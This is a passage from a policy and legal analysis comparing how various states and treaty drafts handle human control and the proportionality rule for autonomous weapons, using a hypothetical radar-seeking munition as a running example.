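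The ministers said the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted only to clarify existing law. It now accepted the call for a ban, but the ministers warned against a definition broad enough to cover the Goalkeeper gun, which defends ships, or the Patriot air-defence missile. They also warned against a definition too narrow to have any practical effect.

It is unclear whether the ban covers the radar munition. The 2015 report treated the Harpy as a weapon that armed forces could lawfully use in suitable conditions. The 2021 report describes the forbidden weapons as ones that learn their own rules and attack "without any human involvement or without the possibility of human intervention". If meeting either of the quoted conditions is enough, the ban covers a munition that nobody can recall. If a weapon must also learn its own rules, the ban does not cover a munition with a fixed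 target profile. Hoekstra and Ollongren write that the ban's main purpose is to preserve human judgement in the deployment of these weapons. This favours the second reading, because the commander of the radar mission has exercised such judgement.

The ministers declined to adopt a fixed definition of meaningful human control. They held that the degree of control should depend on the situation, and that a missile approaching over the open sea calls for different restrictions from a chaotic fight in a densely populated area. They accepted target type, duration, geographical scope and circumstances as a good basis for regulation. These are largely the mission parameters that the United States would leave to the commander.

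The 2022 response was still the basis of Dutch policy in 2024, according to a paper the Netherlands sent to the UN that year. In 2025 the Netherlands warned in a UN submission on military AI that poorly adapted systems could oversimplify military decisions or disregard the specific operational context. By then a Dutch diplomat was chairing the GGE.

The Dutch ministries also paid for research on the subject. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argued that any analysis of human control should centre on how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. This is a useful correction to debates that consider only the last second before impact. But the argument concerns where to look for human judgement, and an elaborate targeting process can still lack an adequate assessment of what might happen beside a particular radar.

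### The United Kingdom: touchpoints and operating parameters

The United Kingdom took a similar view in *Human Machine Touchpoints*, a working paper it submitted to the GGE in August 2018. Its "touchpoints" are the points at which people influence a weapon, from national policy and design through testing and legal review to targeting and the assessment of damage afterwards. The United Kingdom argued that control accumulates over this whole cycle, so a test limited to the moment of firing will miss most of it. Proportionality belongs to the targeting stage, when planners estimate the harm and a commander with access to legal advice authorises the attack.

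At that time, British doctrine also used an unusual definition of autonomous weapons, which had to be able to understand "higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. The campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on legal reviews, objected that no such weapon existed. The government had promised not to develop autonomous weapons, but Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* argued that such a futuristic definition undermined the promise. The group's *Shifting definitions* (2018) then welcomed signs of flexibility in a Ministry of Defence concept note of May 2018.

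The criticism was justified. Under the old definition, the British promise covered only weapons that could understand their commander's intentions. Such a weapon might be able to judge the military value of a radar, so the promise came close to ruling out proportionality assessments by machines. It did not restrict the radar munition, which only compares signals with a target profile.

The Ministry of Defence has since relied on a different test. Its 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". That involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the weapon's operational parameters. The second option covers assessments that a person makes before launch. A British commander who limited the radar munition to one type of target, a square area and two hours could satisfy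 the policy without watching the munition fly, unless the context called for more involvement.

That proviso matters because the policy lets the armed forces decide what the context calls for. If the market opens and the operators have a link to the munition, they have the same duty to cancel the attack under Additional Protocol I as a pilot would. If they have no link, British policy has no separate rule, and the outcome depends on the parameters.

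The ministry's more recent rules, in the November 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), require defence organisations to assign responsibility for AI to senior officials and to manage its ethical and safety risks from design to disposal. This should make it easier to find out who approved the munition for use over farmland, which partly answers Sanders's worry about the Australian system. The directive contains no method for weighing civilian harm against military advantage and no limit on how old the commander's assessment may be.

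In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Tom Watts pointed out to a parliamentary inquiry that British forces had for decades used air-defence weapons, such as the Phalanx gun that protects ships, within set control parameters against attacks that leave little time to react. This is good evidence that parameters can work, but it comes from a setting with few civilians, where the target is an incoming missile and almost any interception is proportionate. Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, is a closer comparison to the radar munition, and the Dutch report of 2015 listed it with the Harpy as a weapon that has most of the features of autonomy.

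The British government has maintained that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It has also held that existing IHL is sufficient, which puts it closer to the US position than to the Dutch one on the need for new law.

### France: limits that command sets and the machine may not change

In April 2021, the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces minister, published an opinion that distinguishes fully autonomous weapons from other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. A fully autonomous weapon can change its own operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, and can act without military command assessing the situation. The committee wanted France to renounce such weapons because they would break the chain of command and nobody could guarantee that they would comply with IHL.

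A partly autonomous weapon may carry out the same critical functions, including identifying and engaging a target, but only as tasks that command has assigned. Command must first assess the situation, and it sets limits of time and space as well as other conditions. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against command giving up its duty to assess the situation.

The radar munition is only partly autonomous in this scheme, even though nobody approves its individual strikes, because it cannot extend its square, add a second type of radar or raise the importance assigned to its mission. A preset harm threshold would also fit the scheme, as long as the munition could not change it. One step in Schmitt and Thurnher's proposal, in which software adjusts the casualty limit for a tank, may not fit within the French line. The software would only be following its instructions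 if command had approved the exact adjustments beforehand, but it would be rewriting its own rules of engagement if it worked out new adjustments from experience.

French officers therefore assess proportionality when they assign the mission, and the time limit they choose determines how long before the strike that assessment can take place. For changes during the mission, France relies partly on a working paper it submitted to the GGE in 2022 with the Netherlands, Germany and four other European states. The seven states wanted a human to approve any substantial change to the mission's parameters, and to be able to deactivate the weapon unless this was technically infeasible.

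The requirement for approval does not help when a market opens beside a radar, because the mission's parameters have not changed. Somebody has to notice the market and deactivate the weapon, and under the 2022 wording they may be unable to do so if the technology does not allow it. The French distinction is a good safeguard against a weapon that exceeds its orders, but not against one that causes excessive harm while staying within them.

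In their paper, the seven states proposed what became known as the two-tier approach. States would treat weapons that cannot comply with IHL as already unlawful, including those completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate the rest. France has continued to support work along these lines in the CCW.

### The Council of Europe: distinction is easier to program

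The two-tier approach also won support in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, where members of 46 national parliaments meet. Its legal affairs committee unanimously adopted a draft resolution in November 2022, and the full report followed in January 2023. In *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, the Swiss rapporteur, Cottier (2023), argues that a well-designed autonomous weapon could comply with the IHL rule of distinction if its programmers made it strike only military targets, but that proportionality calls for judgements based on "values and interpretations of the particular situation rather than on numbers or technical indicators". In the draft resolution, the committee concludes that at least a minimum degree of human control is indispensable.

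Distinction is easier to program than proportionality when the target is military by nature, such as a radar or a warship. Engineers can use known examples to test whether a weapon recognises a type of radar, whereas different armed forces have given radically different answers to the same proportionality scenarios. The four governments' methods work best for these targets. The contrast between distinction and proportionality is much weaker when the targets are people. The Dutch advisers wrote in 2015 that no weapon in the foreseeable future would be able to tell a civilian taking part in hostilities from one firing into the air at a wedding. The ICRC likewise gives the status of people as its main example of something that nobody can reduce to numbers.

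The conclusion about human control does not specify when the human must exercise it. Cottier describes control during development, activation and operation. At activation, the commander needs adequate awareness of the surroundings and of the risks to civilians. Control during operation "may be" necessary to make up for shortcomings at the earlier stages. A human can therefore make the assessment in advance, but this may not always be enough.

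As Cottier put it in the November 2022 version, humans had to validate judgements such as the weighing of likely civilian casualties against military advantage. By January 2023, they had to "endorse" these judgements, on the grounds that they are moral judgements with legal consequences. Either wording might allow software to propose an answer and an officer to accept it. The text would then exclude a munition that weighs harm and advantage by itself, but perhaps not advisory software whose recommendations an officer approves in seconds.

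### An assessment that is hours old

All these approaches face the objection that the facts may change between the assessment and the strike. The commander of the radar mission may be right at noon that the roads are empty, but by half past one the market has opened. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on these weapons, set a standard that would rule out most such delays. It wanted commanders to be fully aware of the target area, to be able to react to changes since the attack was planned, and to have a way to abort it quickly.

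The AIV and the CAVV replied in 2015 that people had used weapons without perfect, real-time awareness of the target since they invented the catapult. Redirecting a projectile or aborting an attack became possible only with advanced modern weapons. Artillery shells and many guided missiles cannot be recalled once fired, although the latest Tomahawk cruise missiles can receive a new target in flight. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft often relies entirely on instruments. If the law allowed no gap between judgement and impact, it would forbid much of what armed forces have lawfully done for centuries.

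This rebuts any claim that a delay is unlawful in itself. It is a weaker defence of autonomous weapons, because the delays differ in what the user knows as well as in length. A shell is usually in the air for a minute or two. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more, but towards a place that somebody has selected and could examine before launch. The user of the radar munition faces the same delay but does not know where the munition will strike.

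A rough calculation shows how the two problems differ. Suppose a missile crew has checked a stretch of road and found it empty, and that in each hour there is a 1% chance that a family of four stops there and stays. After an hour's flight, the expected deaths are 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. If the missile could fly for 24 hours, the chance would be about 21% and the expected deaths about 0.86. For the radar munition, the expected deaths are 0.2 per strike from the first minute, because nobody has checked the sites.

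Defenders of advance assessment reply that commanders can contain the risk with short missions and small areas, but the figures support this only if the two are combined. Cutting the search from two hours to thirty minutes leaves less time for changes such as the market opening, but the 0.2 stays the same because it comes from not knowing the sites rather than from delay. A small area helps because somebody can survey it. If a drone has just checked every place in a valley where a radar could park and found no people nearby, whoever launches the munition knows about as much as the missile crew, and a short mission keeps that knowledge current. The 2015 Dutch report similarly states, in general terms, that effects are more predictable when the task is narrower, the surroundings are more static, the deployment is shorter and the weapon's movement is more restricted.

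None of the four governments has set a figure for how recent a commander's knowledge must be, such as a maximum age for the last survey of the area. There is reason to be cautious about setting one, because an hour-old survey of the open sea is more useful than a ten-minute-old survey of a city street. Without a figure, though, it is hard for anyone outside the armed force to check whether a commander's knowledge was recent enough.

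Another solution is to tie the weapon to the circumstances that the commander assessed. A working paper put to the GGE in March 2023, reproduced in United Nations (2023), would require users to be able to readjust, interrupt or deactivate a weapon if its continued operation would take it outside the context of their legal judgement. The opening of the market would take it outside that context. The commander could comply by keeping a link to the munition and a watch on the area, but where the enemy was jamming the link, the rule would prohibit the launch. The European paper of 2022 would excuse a lack of deactivation that was technically unavoidable, so a sound judgement at noon could be enough even for a munition that nobody can reach after launch.

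## Israel, Russia, Türkiye, India and China: existing law and limits set in advance

Israel, Russia, Türkiye, India and China also accept that people can control a weapon by limiting it before it starts to search. Observers often group them with the United States as the states standing in the way of a treaty, but which states belong to the group depends on the subject. At the GGE's August 2024 session, India, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep to language the GGE had already agreed, according to *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024), a report for the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will. The states that considered a definition essential for progress included China, Russia, Türkiye and the United States. The five also differ on proportionality. China makes it a condition for an acceptable weapon, Russia has described it in its own wording, and Türkiye's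 two main statements of September 2026 do not mention it.

### Israel: who chose the target

Israel places human judgement at every stage of a weapon's life. Yaron (2016), in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told a meeting in Geneva on 13 April that an Israeli military lawyer reviews each new weapon, although Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I. The lawyer asks whether soldiers can use the weapon discriminately, whether it is calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty or custom already restricts it. The lawyer does not ask about proportionality, which makes sense because it depends on the particular attack. But the lawyer can attach restrictions, which become part of the army's directives for using the weapon. A review could clear the radar munition only for uninhabited land.

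On 26 March 2019, Segev (2019) said in *Human Element in the use of lethal force* that, in the later stages, developers must make sure the algorithms suit the circumstances in which the army intends to use the weapon. The person who decides to use it is responsible for using it lawfully and should, "if deemed necessary", confine its use to a certain perimeter or a limited time. The square and the two hours in the radar mission are limits of this kind.

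In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Israel said existing law was a sufficient framework for any future use of these weapons in armed conflict. It objected to judging a weapon's legality by its capabilities without considering where people will use it and what they contribute. It also distinguished the rules of IHL from concepts such as control, predictability and reliability, which may help people follow the rules but are not rules themselves.

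None of these statements directly addresses whether a weapon must itself be able to assess proportionality, or whether an army may use one that cannot do so where it expects no civilians. But Israel's reasoning that legality depends on the circumstances of use suggests that a weapon is not unlawful merely because it cannot weigh lives against military advantage, and that a commander could use it where no civilians are expected. Schmitt and Thurnher drew the same conclusion about tanks in a remote desert. It is harder to infer what Israel would require for the radar mission, where each strike has a 5% chance of killing four people.

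Israel's latest argument concerns the definition of a LAWS. On 1 September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the GGE discussed a draft that excluded a weapon from the definition if people had determined both its specific target and the moment of engagement. Israel wanted to delete the reference to the moment, arguing that what matters is who determines the target and that people who have done so have already made "the critical targeting judgment".

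This is a good argument about distinction but a poor one about proportionality. Suppose a commander programs a missile to hit a particular radar the next time it transmits. The radar is a military objective whether it transmits tonight or next week, but the people around it may change. If there is a 1% chance each hour that a family of four stops there and stays, as in the earlier missile example, the expected deaths from a strike after a week are about 3.3.

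Brazil wanted people to determine the circumstances of the attack as well. It warned that the exclusion could otherwise cover weapons whose operators had chosen a target but knew nothing about the conditions of the strike. Singapore answered that nobody can determine the circumstances exactly, since the weather may change and the enemy may react. It proposed that people take the "anticipated circumstances" into account, which Brazil thought too weak. Singapore's wording is close to the proportionality rule, which also depends on what the attacker expects.

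Israel's amendment would have exempted more weapons from any extra safeguards that states may agree for LAWS. It would not have made a reckless strike lawful, because the proportionality rule also applies to attacks with weapons outside the definition.

### Russia: control by other means

Russia has the longest record of arguing that the law needs no additions. In its working paper of 27 September 2021, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, it called existing regulation "sufficient" and opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. It wrote that the use of these weapons should meet "the criteria of adequacy and proportionality", but did not explain how to apply them. It also said that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make the weapons more predictable and so help with compliance.

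In 2024 the Russian Federation told the UN Secretary-General that military use must respect proportionality "between the military necessity and the damage caused". Unlike the rule in Additional Protocol I, to which Russia is a party, this wording does not mention what the attacker expected. Read literally, it would judge a strike by its outcome, so nobody could use it to program a weapon or instruct a commander. In the radar mission, it would count the zero or four deaths that resulted and ignore the commander's estimate of 0.2. The document is a short submission in an unofficial translation, and the wording is more likely to be careless than to be an attempt to state a different rule.

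The same submission leaves the forms of human control to each state, which may use "means other than direct control". Russia lists eight, among them:

- limits on target types, duration, area and scale of use
- greater reliability, and tests in real operating conditions
- trained operators
- timely intervention and deactivation
- control over production and disposal

Russia's March 2024 working paper for the GGE makes a similar argument. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), which draws on the paper, Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum writes that, in Russia's view, commanders keep oversight by planning the mission and being able to abort it, without taking part in every engagement.

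These methods affect civilians very differently. A smaller search area can keep the munition away from a village. Careful manufacture makes the munition fly where it should, but even a well-made one can still strike beside a market if it hasn't been programmed to avoid it. Russia does not rank the methods or identify any that a commander must use when civilians may be near.

Russia also wants the weapon's control system to allow a human operator "or the upper-level control system" to intervene and deactivate the weapon. The upper-level system may well be another machine, which might save the people at the market but would not be exercising human judgement. Elsewhere in the submission, Russia recommends continuous monitoring by an operator who can end the mission. This is more than the United States or Türkiye would require, but Russia presents it as a measure that could reduce risk rather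 than as a duty.

Russia also defines a LAWS narrowly, as a fully autonomous unmanned system "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of the operator. The radar munition is ordnance, so it would probably fall outside this definition, but existing IHL would still apply to it.

Russia's main humanitarian argument is that these weapons can reduce harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". The argument is reasonable if those attitudes mean hatred or a wish for revenge. But the Council of Europe's rapporteur called weighing civilian deaths against military advantage a moral judgement. Without any moral attitude, there is no basis for deciding that four deaths are too many.

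In June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) added that AI helps armed forces to observe proportionality, because it improves their understanding of the civilian environment and lowers the risk of human error. Like similar American claims, this is an argument for better information more than for autonomy. Russia also wrote that the requirements of international law apply to humans "rather than to machines", a position the United States shares.

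### Türkiye: control as a policy

On 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate fully agreed with human control as a policy but denied that it was a rule of customary IHL. A customary rule needs consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law requires it. In Türkiye's view, practice was still forming and neither condition had yet been sufficiently met. It therefore wanted the GGE to write that human judgement and control "should" involve certain things, instead of describing them as fixed requirements.

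On 4 September, hours before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye said it understood the text's references to control and human judgement as creating no legal standards beyond existing IHL, according to a United Nations transcript. It also understood them as not requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It read the text as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, read each "must" in the text as binding a state only as far as that state's existing obligations go.

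Neither statement mentions proportionality. The September reading fits advance human assessment well, because the commander of the radar mission authorises the square, the time and the type of target, and the munition stays within them. But an officer could authorise these parameters without judging the harm that could happen inside them, for example by approving the square without considering a village in its corner. The proportionality rule would forbid this if excessive harm was foreseeable. Türkiye's statements do not dispute that, but they do not connect the authorisation to the assessment.

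Two of Türkiye's proposals on 1 September would have affected civilians more directly. It supported deleting a limit on the number of engagements, arguing that commanders cannot practicably fix a number in advance for operations with several coordinated platforms. If five of the radar munitions searched together and each could strike four times, they could carry out 20 strikes, and the expected deaths would be 20 × 0.2 = 4, compared with 0.8 if the commander had capped the whole group at four strikes. South Korea also supported the deletion, arguing that a limit on the "scale" of the operation could include the number of strikes. That is true, but a commander could also describe the scale without giving a number.

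Türkiye also proposed that when a weapon changes its own parameters, a human could authorise the modified weapon's later use instead of approving every modification beforehand. It argued that a weapon under jamming or cyberattack must still be able to defend itself, navigate safely and complete its mission. A detour around an air-defence battery need not change which targets the weapon may strike, but completing the mission somewhere else does. If the radar munition extended its square search area by one kilometre on each side, it would search 144 square kilometres instead of 100, and the commander would have assessed none of the added ground. Italy defended human intervention when parameters change significantly, because weapons that keep learning could otherwise alter their limits and engage targets that nobody intended. Türkiye's narrower statement three days later referred to functions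 within parameters that a human had already authorised.

### India: accountability and agreed language

India said at a UN session in June 2026 that human accountability must remain central to military decisions involving AI, NDTV reported. Its representative, Singh, wanted discussion of autonomous weapons to stay grounded in "operational realities" and to respect national jurisdictions. He also pointed to an Indian framework for trustworthy AI in defence, based on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy.

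Accountability does not determine when the proportionality judgement must be made, because a commander can be held accountable for a decision taken two hours or two weeks before a strike. None of the framework's five principles provides a method for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, although a reliable weapon makes the harm easier to predict.

In Geneva in August 2024, India and others wanted to keep to agreed language, Varella reported, and Pakistan replied that the GGE would not have needed a three-year mandate just to readopt its earlier conclusions. India also sided with Israel and China on keeping the word "lethal". Israel argued that the word kept the talks from covering police work and other subjects outside the CCW's expertise. These arguments support a narrow text that leaves much to each government, but they do not imply that a machine may make the proportionality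 judgment.

### China: a ban on weapons with five traits

China is the only one of the five whose own paper proposes banning some autonomous weapons. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), dated 9 August, divides them into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It suggests that states could prohibit the unacceptable ones by treaty, following the example of the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. Such a weapon has five traits, and the ban would apply to weapons that have all of them. The radar munition does not, even if the enemy has jammed its link:

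| Trait | What it means in China's paper | Radar munition without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficiently lethal payload | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguable, since a human set its limits |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can end the operation once it has started | Yes, until its two hours run out |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it strikes one type of radar |
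| Evolution | It learns and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its target profile is fixed |

A weapon that lacks any one of the traits falls outside the ban. Almost any weapon with a target profile and a boundary lacks the fourth, and a weapon whose software does not learn after activation lacks the fifth. Banning the remaining weapons would also add little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that strike without regard to the target.

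*China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes an article that criticises the definition for setting "an extremely high threshold" for regulation. The post also reports that Chinese delegates interviewed for the article did not consider the definition narrow, because they expected rapid progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in countries such as the United States. That expectation would be a good reason to ban such weapons early, but it does not explain why a weapon should need all five traits. A weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately would be dangerous even if it never learned.

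China's standard for acceptable weapons is much more demanding. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, humans must be able to suspend them "at any time", and they must comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. The radar munition meets this standard only while its link works. Once the enemy jams the link, the munition is neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and the paper does not explain how to treat such weapons. If China applied the standard strictly, its position would be stricter than that of Türkiye, which wants to preserve autonomy for periods of jamming. But China would let each country decide on its own measures, so the standard may have little practical effect.

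The 2022 paper does not describe how a weapon or its user should assess proportionality. China's *Working paper* (27 November 2025) calls for military AI to comply with IHL and "strive to minimize collateral casualties", but does not mention the proportionality rule. The quoted phrase is closer to the duty to take precautions, because an attacker who reduces the expected deaths from 20 to 10 may have minimised them, but 10 deaths may still be excessive for an attack on one radar.

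On 1 September 2026 China, too, opposed excluding a weapon from the definition only if its operator knows in advance the moment it will engage. It observed that armed forces have had passively triggered weapons since the First World War and that their operators cannot know the exact moment in advance. The condition would therefore bring many weapons that China does not consider autonomous into the definition. The ICRC, by contrast, counts mines as autonomous weapons because their operators cannot know that moment.

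### What "sufficient" could mean

States agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, but they disagree about whether its existing rules are sufficient. The majority at the November 2026 review conference argued that states had not designed the law for automated targeting decisions, according to Jurist.

The claim could also mean that existing rules are specific enough to determine what a commander must do. For the radar mission, they would have to specify whether the commander must assess each strike or the mission as a whole, whether someone must be able to stop the munition, and how recent the information about the roads must be. Governments that accept the same proportionality rule answer these questions differently. The ICRC thinks the user must be able to foresee the effects of every strike, while Israel sees predictability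 as a concept that may help in applying the rules.

Russia's own paper of June 2026 casts doubt on this meaning. In it, Russia wrote that a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing law applies in practice to military AI is "a necessary precondition" for states to fulfil their obligations. If states do not yet have that understanding, existing law alone is not enough for them to do so.

Russia can reply that an agreed interpretation is not a new law and that states can record it without a treaty. This makes its position consistent, but requires it to be willing to agree on an interpretation. In August 2024 it opposed a paragraph that would have required the effects of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In 2025 it rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement" as a concept with no general relation to law. Russia calls reliability subjective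 when others propose it, yet puts reliability first on its own list of ways to exercise control. If every state can choose its own forms of control, the resulting understanding will not be very unified.

Finally, "sufficient" may mean that the rules would protect civilians well enough if everyone obeyed them. Russia argues that faithfully implementing the rules can address the concerns about these weapons. Mako tests this against Russia's conduct in Ukraine. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam, so the operator can watch and abort throughout the flight. Russian forces have nevertheless used such drones to hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, according to the Lieber Institute article, and casualties from them were 120% higher than in 2024.

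This is strong evidence that human control does not protect civilians from an operator who wants to kill them. It does little to show that a rule is missing, because existing law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and humans are choosing these drones' targets. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same compliance problem. The evidence does count against letting each state choose its own safeguards without any outside check.

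### What a treaty would add

If existing law already requires human judgement about each attack, a treaty that repeated this would create no new duty for a state that reads the law that way, but it could still fix how and when people must exercise that judgement. It could also bind Israel, India and Türkiye if they joined, without proof of a customary rule. Ireland told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that the CCW exists because general principles need elaboration when new weapons appear. It wanted to prevent "a single pre-activation determination standing in for human judgment indefinitely", and proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. Switzerland added that a prior assessment is not enough unless people also take the technical and operational measures that give it effect.

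Opponents of such elaboration reasonably worry that a text presented as only explaining the law may change it, and that a state that accepted the explanation could be bound by more than it agreed to. Türkiye tried to prevent this with its statement of 4 September. The worry is a reason to identify new duties as new, which a treaty does better than an interpretation.

If existing law does not require human judgement about each attack, Israel and Türkiye are right that a requirement of human control would be new. But calling existing law "sufficient" would then mean that a lawful result is enough, and that a weapon that weighed harm and advantage well would be acceptable even if no person had considered the strike. None of the five states openly defends this position. Russia holds that the law's requirements apply to humans, and Segev told the GGE that human judgement "will always be an integral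 part" of any process involving these weapons.

Segev describes human judgement as something Israel expects always to be present, while supporters of a treaty want to make it a duty. If Israel is right, a duty to exercise some judgement would restrict it very little. A duty that specified how much, for instance by requiring a fresh look at the area before each strike, would restrict it more, and Israel's objection to turning a practical concept into a rule is strongest against a duty of that kind.

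The premise that the law binds people also supports the case for new rules. The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that some see accountability gaps in IHL because it places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. Russia answers that the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible. But if nobody could have foreseen the market or watched the munition, 20 people may die without that official having broken the law. A treaty could forbid launching a munition over an area nobody has checked if nobody can watch the munition.

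## States seeking a treaty: proportionality must stay with people

Many governments want a treaty that requires people to judge proportionality, and several have drafted rules for one. Pakistan, the State of Palestine and a mainly Latin American group mention proportionality in their drafts of 2022 and 2023. Austria's proposed rules specify what a commander must be able to judge before launch, but do not name proportionality. All four drafts appear to let a commander judge proportionality in advance. They differ from the American approach mainly in how tightly they restrict the weapon and in requiring that somebody can still stop it.

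### How many states support new rules

In 2022, 70 states backed a joint statement on autonomous weapons. Austria and ten other countries followed it in 2023 with the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, according to *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (Kmentt 2026), a speech by Austria's ambassador in Geneva. In February 2023, Costa Rica co-hosted the first meeting of Latin American and Caribbean governments on these weapons. Its main outcome was the Belén Communiqué, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. The Caribbean Community adopted a declaration in favour of a binding treaty that September. By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of such a treaty.

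The largest figure is weaker evidence of support for a treaty. Austria told the General Assembly in 2025 that 166 states had supported the previous year's resolution, but that resolution set up informal consultations, and a state can vote for more talks without wanting a treaty. Kmentt also observed that only a few countries are developing these weapons. Many of the supporters would therefore give up little by accepting strict limits, although others might still use such weapons against them.

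### Proportionality in the drafts

The State of Palestine (2023) objected most plainly to programming the rule. In a working paper submitted to the GGE that March, it argued that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control lack the judgement for "case-by-case balancing tests" in the endlessly changing situations of a battlefield, and that "they cannot be preprogramed to deal with them". In the radar mission, a programmer would have to foresee the market, the cancelled air raid, the radars already destroyed and every combination of these.

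Palestine limits this objection to weapons without meaningful human control. If a person has enough control, that person can do the balancing instead of the weapon. The objection therefore rules out weighing by a machine, but not a commander's assessment before launch. It also counts against a casualty limit that a programmer fixes years ahead, because the programmer is trying to settle situations that are still unknown.

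Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) claims that machines cannot replace the "human factor" in the law "regardless of their sophistication". Pakistan would ban weapons whose decisions on the use of force are not under human control. It would also ban, in all circumstances, weapons whose incidental harm "exceeds the direct military advantage anticipated".

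Pakistan's wording differs from Additional Protocol I in two ways. First, harm can only "exceed" an advantage if both are measured on one scale. The Protocol's test avoids this because it is whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Second, Pakistan's ban applies to the weapon instead of the attack. Almost any bomb would cause excessive harm if dropped in the wrong place, so a literal reading would ban most of the world's weapons. The American-backed draft articles avoid this problem with the word "invariably", but as a result they ban very little. Pakistan probably means weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the rule, though its text does not specify this.

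Argentina and others' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), which has eleven sponsors, seven of them Latin American, would become a sixth protocol to the CCW. It defines meaningful human control as the human judgement and intervention needed "to ensure the maintenance of human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability". Control is therefore insufficient if it does not allow a commander to judge proportionality. This test is sensible, but it leaves the required amount of control almost as undefined as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" does.

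The draft protocol's main ban covers weapons designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" whose use does not comply with IHL. Read literally, it applies only to weapons that meet both conditions, so it would add nothing to existing law. The Philippine Mission in Geneva (2022), which represents one of the sponsors, described these as two separate bans. The drafting flaw matters less because another clause obliges states to keep meaningful human control over every weapon with autonomous functions, throughout its life cycle. A 2023 version had 14 sponsors, according to the list of working papers from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

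### How early a commander may judge

Palestine defines an autonomous weapon as one whose user acts at activation, so the user has to make any assessment before the strike. Palestine says the user must be able to "reasonably anticipate" how the weapon will function, and determine with reasonable certainty the type of target, the place, the duration and the amount of force. But it also wants users to have real-time awareness of the surroundings, because a military target may be off limits at a particular moment if civilians are nearby.

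Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023) requires, as discussed above, that users be able to stop a weapon once it leaves the context they assessed. They must also understand what will trigger the weapon, including by mistake, and limit its duration, area and number of strikes "to the extent necessary to enable them to make informed judgements". The limits therefore vary with the setting. A commander might allow a search of several hours over the open sea but only a few minutes among farms. These requirements are close to those in the American-backed draft articles, except that Austria would ban a weapon that cannot meet them.

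Pakistan does not specify which decision it means by "human control over the decision to use force". The Dutch advisers held that the decision is made when a Harpy is launched, so in their view the commander of the radar mission makes it at noon. If the munition's dive at each radar is a new decision, a person would have to approve every strike. The rest of Pakistan's proposal suggests that it means the launch, because limits on a weapon's duration and area would have little purpose if someone approved each strike.

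Palestine calls a human input "nominal" if it brings no wider information to the decision, for example when someone accepts a target without considering what it is. A weapon with only nominal inputs still counts as autonomous, so an officer who confirms a recommendation in a few seconds does not take the weapon outside the treaty. Outsiders would find this definition hard to apply, because the record of an approval may not show whether the officer considered the target.

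Several states returned to timing in the GGE's last session of 2026, while discussing which weapons count as autonomous. According to a United Nations transcript, Ireland supported Brazil's point that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. Bangladesh wanted human control to cover specific targets, not just a category of targets. Cameroon argued that human programming is "not enough in itself" to establish control when the weapon uses force. Mexico proposed that a weapon still count as autonomous if people have determined only "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof".

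Under Mexico's wording, the radar munition would count as autonomous because its commander chose a type of radar. A treaty would then restrict it but not ban it. The chair reminded delegates that the paragraph was not about human control, which other paragraphs would cover.

### Whether someone must be able to stop the weapon

The drafts are strictest about intervention. Pakistan would require that a human be able to interrupt the weapon "during all stages of operation and use". Under the draft protocol, meaningful human control includes operators being able to supervise a weapon effectively and abort its operation. Austria's rule on weapons leaving the assessed context also requires that users be able to reach the weapon. Palestine's wording is a little less clear. It requires features that allow a human to supervise and intervene "where necessary to interrupt and deactivate the system".

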